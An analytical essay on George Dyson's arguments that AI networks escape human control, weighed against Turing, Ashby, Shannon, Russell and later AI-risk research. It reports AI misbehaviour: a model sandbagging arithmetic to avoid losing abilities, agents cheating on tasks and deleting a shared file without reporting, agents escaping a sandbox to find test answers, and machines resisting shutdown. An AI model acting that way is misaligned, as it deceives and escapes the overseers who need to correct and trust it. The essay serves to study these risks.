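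Feedback works more slowly in search than in traffic. A search engine records how people connect words, pages and questions, and people then learn connections from its results. They click on pages that rank high and write pages meant to rank high, and both feed back into the record. In *Analogia*, Dyson compares this to a dictionary, which catalogues a language but over time also defines it. The comparison is apt, but dictionaries also have editors. Engineers similarly decide what a ranking system rewards, even if they can't foresee all the pages people will write to rank well.

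Dyson treats social networks in the same way. He says a central database of friendships would have been too much work to keep up to date beyond a small college, so it was better to hand out simple code and let members update the network themselves, until the record of who knows whom became the social network itself. He seems to have Facebook in mind, but the description is only half right. Facebook's members update the network, but the company keeps the records on its own servers and decides which posts people see.

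*Childhood's End* is inconsistent about who is in control. Dyson writes that "No one is at the controls", and soon afterwards that "new gatekeepers" rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. The two statements can be reconciled if he means that companies control what people see but not everything that results. He also says that economies have long been hybrid networks of the same kind, with information moving at the speed of gold and silver. Nobody plans all the purchases in an economy, yet a central bank can slow it down by raising interest rates. Dyson's examples give no reason to think that search engines and traffic maps are beyond this kind of partial control.

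### Turing's oracle and von Neumann's brain

Dyson looks for famous precursors to his analog machines, as he did with Leibniz's marbles. In *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, a talk to scientists and writers, Dyson (2019) complained that people read Turing's 1936 paper but never get to "Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals", from 1939. That paper introduced the oracle machine, which Dyson called "a non-deterministic machine". He added that Turing had already realized that deterministic machines were not that interesting.

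The paper doesn't support this. An oracle machine follows a table of rules, like the machines of 1936, until it reaches one special state. It then asks a yes-or-no question of the oracle, a source of answers that Turing says "cannot be a machine". The machine enters one of two further states, depending on the answer, and goes back to following the table. Since the oracle always gives the correct answer, the same machine with the same starting tape always does the same thing. Turing says the number describing such a machine determines its behaviour "uniquely". He used oracle machines to show that some problems lie outside a class he called number-theoretic, and did not offer them as a design for a mind.

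In the theory of computing, a nondeterministic machine is one whose rules allow more than one next move from the same situation. The reference article *Oracle machine* treats a deterministic Turing machine with an oracle as a normal case. Dyson has apparently confused oracle machines, which can do what no ordinary machine can, with machines whose moves are not fixed. He has some support, because *Alan Turing*, an essay on Turing's work, calls oracle machines "only partially mechanical" and likens them to the choice machines that Turing mentioned in 1936. A choice machine stops at certain points until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice, which is much closer to what Dyson wanted.

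The "unorganised machine" that Turing described in 1948 suits Dyson's argument much better than the oracle does. It was a collection of connected, neuron-like parts that training would organize, so its abilities would come from its connections and its training. The New York Review of Books traces the neural networks behind ChatGPT to this idea.

Dyson's argument is stronger where it draws on von Neumann, who died in 1957 leaving an unfinished book, *The Computer and the Brain*. Von Neumann thought the nervous system used a different notation from arithmetic, one in which "the meaning is conveyed by the statistical properties of the message" (quoted in *All quotes from John von Neumann's*). In binary, the number 100 is written 1100100, and losing the first digit leaves 36. If a nerve instead signals 100 by firing 100 times in a second, losing one pulse leaves 99. This notation needs far more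 pulses but tolerates mistakes.

Dyson summed this up by saying that the brain is "pulse frequency coded, not digitally coded". Von Neumann was more careful. He treated a single nerve pulse as a two-valued marker, present or absent, and wrote that the nervous system has "a prima facie digital character", as *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) points out. The pulses are digital, but their frequency carries the message. This mixture fits Dyson's argument, which depends on digital parts adding up to something that isn't digital, but it makes it harder to draw a sharp contrast between digital computers and analog brains.

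### The objections of Hillis, Gershenfeld and Lloyd

In his 2019 talk, Dyson also used the mathematics of infinity to make his most ambitious claim about analog computing. A line has infinitely many points, and each half of it has as many points as the whole. He took this to mean that "the smallest analog system has the full power of the continuum", and that no number of digital machines can match it.

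Danny Hillis asked whether he was making too much of the distinction between continuous and discrete. "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it," Dyson replied. Hillis said that both analog and digital machines have to deal with noise, or random disturbance of the signal. Analog systems generally do this by accepting only a certain range of frequencies, and digital systems by allowing only certain signal levels, so that a slightly wrong voltage still counts as a 0 or a 1. He regarded both methods as engineering tricks, with many possibilities in between. When Dyson brought up the distinction again, Hillis answered that halving an analog signal doubles the noise relative to the signal that remains.

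The physicist Neil Gershenfeld added that making an analog signal more precise takes more power. By his rule, the size of a signal's random fluctuations multiplied by the power it consumes is constant, so halving the fluctuations doubles the power. A perfectly precise continuous quantity would therefore need unlimited power.

Seth Lloyd, also a physicist, thought Claude Shannon had settled the question in 1946. Shannon's paper, "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", is from 1948, but Lloyd was right about what it shows. A continuous signal with limited power and a limited range of frequencies, sent through noise, can carry only so many bits a second. Under the usual assumption about the noise, the limit is

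C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the range of frequencies in hertz and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A line with a range of 3,000 Hz and a ratio of 1,000 can carry 3,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 29,900 bits a second. Doubling the signal's power raises this only to about 32,900. The signal may pass through infinitely many values, but noise hides all the finer differences between them. Dyson's argument from infinity fails for any machine that someone could build.

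There was even some evidence that continuous signals tend to become discrete. The psychologist Tom Griffiths described an experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues in which people reproduced the sounds of a slide whistle, which can play any pitch in its range. As the sounds passed from person to person, they quickly turned into a set of distinct, repeated elements. Griffiths compared this to spoken language, which listeners break up into separate sounds.

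Before Lloyd and Griffiths spoke, Hillis had pointed out that people were using "analog" to mean different things. The word can refer to continuous signals. It can also mean that a computation has the same structure as the thing it represents, as a map does, and such a computation can be continuous or discrete. Whether a machine stores its algorithm separately or has it built into its structure is a separate question. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the important thing was how a system is organized, whatever kind of signals it uses.

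This is close to the position Dyson fell back on. He said that nervous systems have no program, and that "we're fooling ourselves" if we think a program somewhere has control. The objections about noise and precision don't affect that claim. Despite his criticism, Hillis soon afterwards described his own outlook as "closest to George Dyson's", in a talk on how simple things combine into complicated ones. Dyson could drop the continuous signals and keep nearly everything he wanted to say about control, but "analog" would then be a confusing word for it.

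### Digital chips and learned weights

Dyson's argument has so far done badly as a claim about hardware, because the leading AI models of 2025 and 2026 run on digital chips. In 2019 he expected drones, self-driving cars and phones to drive the development of neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells directly in silicon. He contrasted these chips with the neural networks of computer science, which he described as mostly simulations on digital computers, but the simulated networks succeeded.

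Neuromorphic and analog chips exist, mainly for research and specialized uses. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons that exchange brief pulses, but its circuits are digital. In 2023 IBM researchers described a chip that is analog in the ordinary sense. It stores a neural network's numbers as the electrical conductance of some 35 million memory cells and does arithmetic by letting currents add up. The researchers used it for speech recognition. The appeal of such chips is that they save energy. Hillis agreed in 2019 that engineers had pushed digital technology too far and that analog parts might do some jobs better, though he saw nothing fundamental in this.

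In his answer for Edge, Dyson allowed for analog devices that run "as higher-level processes on a substrate of digital components". Language models come fairly close to that description. A model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. Engineers write the code that adjusts the weights during training and the code that runs the model, but nobody writes the weights themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Yascha Mounk that these models begin with "no innate knowledge of language" and learn it from data. The code that runs a model does not contain the rules by which it answers a question. Dyson's statement that complexity lies in the connections and not in the code described such systems well, several years before most people had used one.

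Even so, the models don't fit Dyson's division between digital heredity and analog control. What an animal learns is in its brain and dies with it. A model's weights serve as its nervous system, but they are also a file, which anyone who has it can copy exactly, as a cell copies DNA. Engineers can keep an old version, compare it with a new one and go back to it if the new one behaves badly, which nobody can do with a brain. In the 2019 discussion Dyson said that an analog control system has no program in which altering a single bit would alter the result. Changing a model's weights can change the outcome, although the effect is often hard to predict.

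Some writers still think that the continuous signals matter. In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (2026), the science writer Roger Highfield raises the question in relation to consciousness and doubts that digital computation can reproduce everything a brain does. In a chaotic system tiny differences grow quickly, so a digital computer's rounding errors soon spoil its predictions, but noise does the same to an analog computer's. A machine also does not have to reproduce a brain, or be conscious, to take control.

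Dyson made the analog argument between 2015 and 2020, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so applying it to language models goes beyond what he wrote. The photographer Christopher Michel describes a more recent view in his profile *George Dyson: The Canoe and the Code*, which Malik (2025) quoted in *George Dyson on AI* in May 2025. Michel reports that Dyson is less concerned about the usual apocalyptic fears than about "Good AI", which works so well that people gradually hand over their judgment, critical thinking and curiosity. The profile mentions neither language models nor analog computing. This worry is much closer to the one Dyson expressed in 2000, that people would grow stupid, than to his analog argument, and it doesn't depend on whether the machines have a program.

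## Whether intelligent machines can be designed to stay under control

Dyson rejects the hope that, even if nobody controls the networks already running, people might design the next machines to stay under control. He writes at the end of *The Third Law* that 'Provably "good" AI is a myth', a conclusion he reaches through three laws of artificial intelligence.

### The three laws

In Dyson's wording, Ashby's law is that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. He credits von Neumann with the law that a complex system is its own simplest description, so any attempt to reduce its behaviour to a formula makes things more complicated. Dyson adds a third law of his own, that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand.

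Dyson points out that people can build things they don't understand. This is a loophole in the third law, which might otherwise reassure people that they can't build intelligence without understanding it. He thinks no supervision by programmers and "their ethical advisers" can ever close the loophole, and that our relationship with true AI will therefore be "a matter of faith, not proof".

Ashby's version of his law is narrower than Dyson's. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he describes regulation as a game. One player chooses a disturbance, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome. Ashby assumes that if the regulator's response stays the same, different disturbances produce different outcomes. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, any one outcome can occur at most once under each response, so at most three disturbances can lead to it. The 12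 disturbances must therefore lead to at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes, however well the regulator plays. The regulator would need 12 responses to guarantee a single outcome.

This theorem concerns the number of disturbances and responses. It doesn't require the regulator to be as complex as what it regulates. Ashby writes of very large systems that "Largeness in itself is not the source" of the difficulty. He also relaxes his assumption to let each response give the same outcome for several disturbances. If it does so for four, the minimum number of outcomes falls to 12/(3 × 4) = 1, and three responses may be enough.

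His example of a thermostat in a water bath shows how little a regulator may need to know. The thermostat can't detect that someone is about to put a cold flask in the water or has left a door open. It reacts only when the temperature changes, so it can never be perfect, but it can use small errors to prevent large ones. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* notes that the popular strong version of the law, which is close to Dyson's, "does not hold in general". For example, a bacterium finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment with only two actions, moving at random more often or less often.

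Ashby gives Dyson some support. A regulator with a fixed capacity can exert only a limited amount of control, and reorganizing it won't raise the limit. Ashby applied this even to Hitler, whose control over Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more". By the same reasoning, a small team can't regulate everything that a large network of AI systems does. But Ashby advised anyone in this position to choose what to control, and to look for regularities that make the disturbances less varied than they seem. His law leaves open whether people can control the few things about AI that matter most to them.

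Von Neumann was also more cautious than Dyson suggests. His 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* discussed how the brain recognizes that two shapes are alike. He said it was "not at all certain" that in this domain a real object might not be the simplest description of itself, but he still expected a new logical theory to explain such systems. Dyson turned this conjecture into the defining feature of complex systems. Even if Dyson is right, his law applies only to complete descriptions. A完整 description of a million random bits almost certainly can't be much shorter than the bits themselves, but it's easy to count the ones.

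The loophole is the best-supported step in Dyson's argument. In the same lecture, von Neumann thought it unlikely that people could build much more complex automata without "a very advanced and subtle theory of automata and information", but the companies that built today's language models had no such theory.

The third law is a conjecture that depends heavily on what "understand" means. A programmer can understand every line of a simple chess program and still lose to it because she can't work out its moves in advance. If understanding the program in this way is enough to rule it out as intelligent, the law is true by definition. If understanding means predicting everything a system will do, the law is more plausible, but people rarely need to understand something that well before they rely on it.

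Researchers can also partly understand an AI model. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The team said its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. This is more understanding than the third law would lead you to expect, but far too little to certify a model as safe.

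### What a proof of safety would cover

Engineers can prove some properties of a system without understanding all of it. Suppose a program that nobody understands sets the speed of a lift, and a separate device cuts the power and applies the brakes whenever the lift exceeds a speed limit. To prove that the lift will stop in time, engineers need an accurate model of the device, the brakes and the lift, but not of the program. They can't prove in this way that the program will take people to the right floor.

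The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also contributed a chapter to *Possible Minds* (2019), the book containing Dyson's essay, has the more ambitious aim of proving that an AI system will be beneficial. His slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) start from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want. A machine that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off because, as Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In an interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he said that a machine certain of its objective would keep pursuing it even if people told it that it was destroying the world.

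Russell's remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about its purpose. He sets out three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. People therefore don't have to write down all their values in advance.

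Suppose a machine is unsure whether an action will help its owner. The action is worth 10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the machine waits for the owner, who knows which case it is and will stop a harmful action, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Given this uncertainty, a machine that works only for its owner's benefit will leave the off switch in the owner's hands.

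The result is weaker when owners make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, the value of waiting falls to 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. The machine also has less reason to defer as it learns more about what its owner wants. If it becomes 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it should wait only if the owner errs less than 5 per cent of the time.

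The proof shows how a machine with this objective would behave, but somebody still has to build one and confirm that it has the objective. Companies train language models in other ways, and nobody can read a model's objective from its weights. Dyson's loophole is a serious problem at this step.

Russell also co-wrote a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which begins its list of people who warned about advanced AI with Butler's letter of 1863. He and his co-authors want developers to give a quantitative guarantee of safety, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. The guarantee would have three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of harm. In the lift example, these are the model of the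 lift and its brakes, the speed limit, and the engineers' proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't replace such a guarantee. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also compares AI with bridges. Before engineers had better theory, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. The failure rate is now below 0.4 per cent a decade. The comparison is encouraging, but an intelligent machine, unlike a bridge, might look for weaknesses in its engineers' calculations.

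The difficulty is building a model of the world that covers every future effect that matters to the specification. That is feasible for a lift, but the model for an AI that trades shares or advises millions of voters would have to include how all the people it affects react. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to define formally, and that technical solutions won't be enough unless developers worldwide adopt them. Systems that are each safe on their own can also have bad effects together, much as drivers who each follow a traffic map can all end up with slower trips. Dyson is wrong that proof has no place in AI safety, but he is probably right that nobody will prove a general-purpose AI "good" without qualification.

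### Goals, competition and gradual disempowerment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at least as pessimistic as Dyson. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they too stress that companies grow AI models through training without understanding the result. But they expect training to produce a superhuman system with goals that nobody intended, and they think it would kill everyone in pursuing them. In Dyson's account, networks can escape human control without such goals or a single system in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI, which makes sense if the danger comes from a machine that somebody has to build. A ban would do little about the control that Dyson thinks has already passed to search engines, markets and maps.

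In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, came closer to Dyson's 1997 thesis. He argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition between developers may make selection a dominant force in AI development. He calls a trait selfish if it expands the influence of AIs at people's expense, whatever the AI intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, gives the example of AIs that help people develop successors that are more intelligent but happen to be harder to interpret. If such systems sell better, the market will favour machines that people understand less, which would explain the third law in a way that Dyson did not.

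Hendrycks predicts which traits will spread, whereas Dyson mostly describes a process. The weak point of Hendrycks's prediction is that customers and regulators also select AIs, and they may reject ones that deceive them. Hendrycks allows that global coordination could prevent the competition and so "thwart natural selection", though he says such coordination would be unprecedented.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to Dyson's later view. It describes how people could lose control without any AI seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers, who mostly live on those wages, account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI does the work, people will earn and spend a smaller share. A government funded by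 taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can use their growing wealth to influence the government. All this could happen even if every AI does exactly what its user asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is "not sufficient".

This improves on Dyson's account because it explains why people would lose control, and you can look for signs of it happening. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions. They also propose remedies, such as taxing AI revenues and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The objection is fair,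 because people who are losing income and influence may well disrupt the process.

### Intelligence that does not reveal itself

Dyson also thinks that people might not know if machines had already become intelligent. In his 2015 answer for Edge, he wrote that real AI would be "intelligent enough to not reveal itself". In Turing's test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Dyson reversed this in his 2019 talk, saying that the real test is whether a machine is intelligent enough to hide its intelligence. He took the idea from a mathematician who used von Neumann's game theory to argue that if there is a God, the payoff is higher if God stays hidden.

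Nobody can test Dyson's idea that a machine might hide its intelligence, because a machine that hides it perfectly looks the same as one that has none. Finding no sign of intelligence therefore doesn't make hidden intelligence any more likely. Hiding also requires something to hide from and a reason to hide, so the idea fits a single system with goals much better than a network with no central control.

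At the same talk the art historian Caroline Jones asked whether Dyson meant that people should have faith in AI's "self-organizing benignity". He said no, he meant that he was willing to believe without proof that real AI exists, and that "Lack of proof is not proof of lack of existence." That is true, but it applies equally to anything else whose existence is unproven. When Jones suggested that he was advocating "faith without worship", he agreed, and said he was more suspicious than Wiener. Believing that a machine is intelligent does not require trusting it, so this faith differs from the one in *The Third Law*, which concerns whether AI will be good.

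Researchers can test a narrower version of the claim. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet documents showing that a high arithmetic score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. The model then deliberately did worse at arithmetic. The researchers could detect this because they also had its scores without the documents. Detecting it would have been much harder for an ability the model had never shown.

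### "NSA: The Decision Problem"

Dyson made his most practical proposals in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed how much internet data the US National Security Agency was collecting. Dyson (2013) argued in *NSA: The Decision Problem* that the agency's final aim was to learn what people think, and that it could guess this well enough from the links between their searches and messages. He expected the next step to be an attempt to eliminate dangerous ideas themselves.

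Dyson thought this was bound to fail because Turing had shown in 1936 that no general procedure can determine in advance what every possible program will do. He concluded that "no firewall that admits anything new can ever keep everything dangerous out". A filter strict enough to stop every dangerous idea would also stop original ones. In a post for Scientific American, *NSA and the problem of distinguishing good ideas from bad ones*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar agreed that the limit is fundamental and that no amount of computing power would remove it.

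Turing's result supports only a weaker claim, that no method gives the right answer for every program. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, and a filter can reject any program it can't prove safe. Such a filter would also reject many harmless programs, so Dyson is right about that drawback. But Turing's result is about programs rather than ideas, and the case against policing ideas is more political than mathematical.

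The essay describes a "fundamental decision" about whether human or machine intelligence gets the upper hand. The agency had argued that if only machines looked at the data, legally nobody had read it. Dyson thought this alone should alarm people. He didn't want to turn the computers off, but he wanted governments to collect data openly. He thought reasonable people might accept a global store of internet data if an open court controlled access. He also wanted governments to give up weaponized code and autonomous weapons, "unilaterally if need be", as most countries had given up poison gas.

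The writer Nicholas Carr (2013) replied in *Carr Responds to Dyson* that Dyson should have gone further. He pointed out that the agency relied on systems that internet companies had built to study their customers. In 2006 AOL released the searches of more than half a million members with the names removed, and reporters identified one woman within hours. Carr wanted the same openness from Google, Facebook and other companies. He was right that the danger starts as soon as anyone records the data. Dyson (2013) did not take this up in *Three Additional Points*. He suggested instead that mass surveillance might show there were far fewer terrorists than officials claimed, just as spy satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than Americans feared.

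These recommendations assume that governments can still decide how to use their machines. Dyson's later essays mostly lack such proposals, although his analog argument doesn't rule them out.

### Evidence from late 2026

For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which the AI agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

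Such a wide range suggests that developers' choices make a great difference, which counts against Dyson's view that design can't keep AI under control. But even the best model cheated at a rate that would mean 8,000 cases in a million tasks. Tests can also miss cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to look for it in its own evaluations and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds. At least one serious failure has occurred outside such scenarios. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

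People are still closely involved in building AI. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the code. In November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. His statement is compatible with the 88 per cent figure, which shows that people take part in most changes, but not how well they understand them or whether they could refuse to make them while competing with other laboratories.

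On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The estimate comes from a forecasting model and could be well off. If it is roughly right, a leading company can pause its largest training run and barely change when dangerous AI arrives, which fits Dyson's view much better than the results on cheating do.
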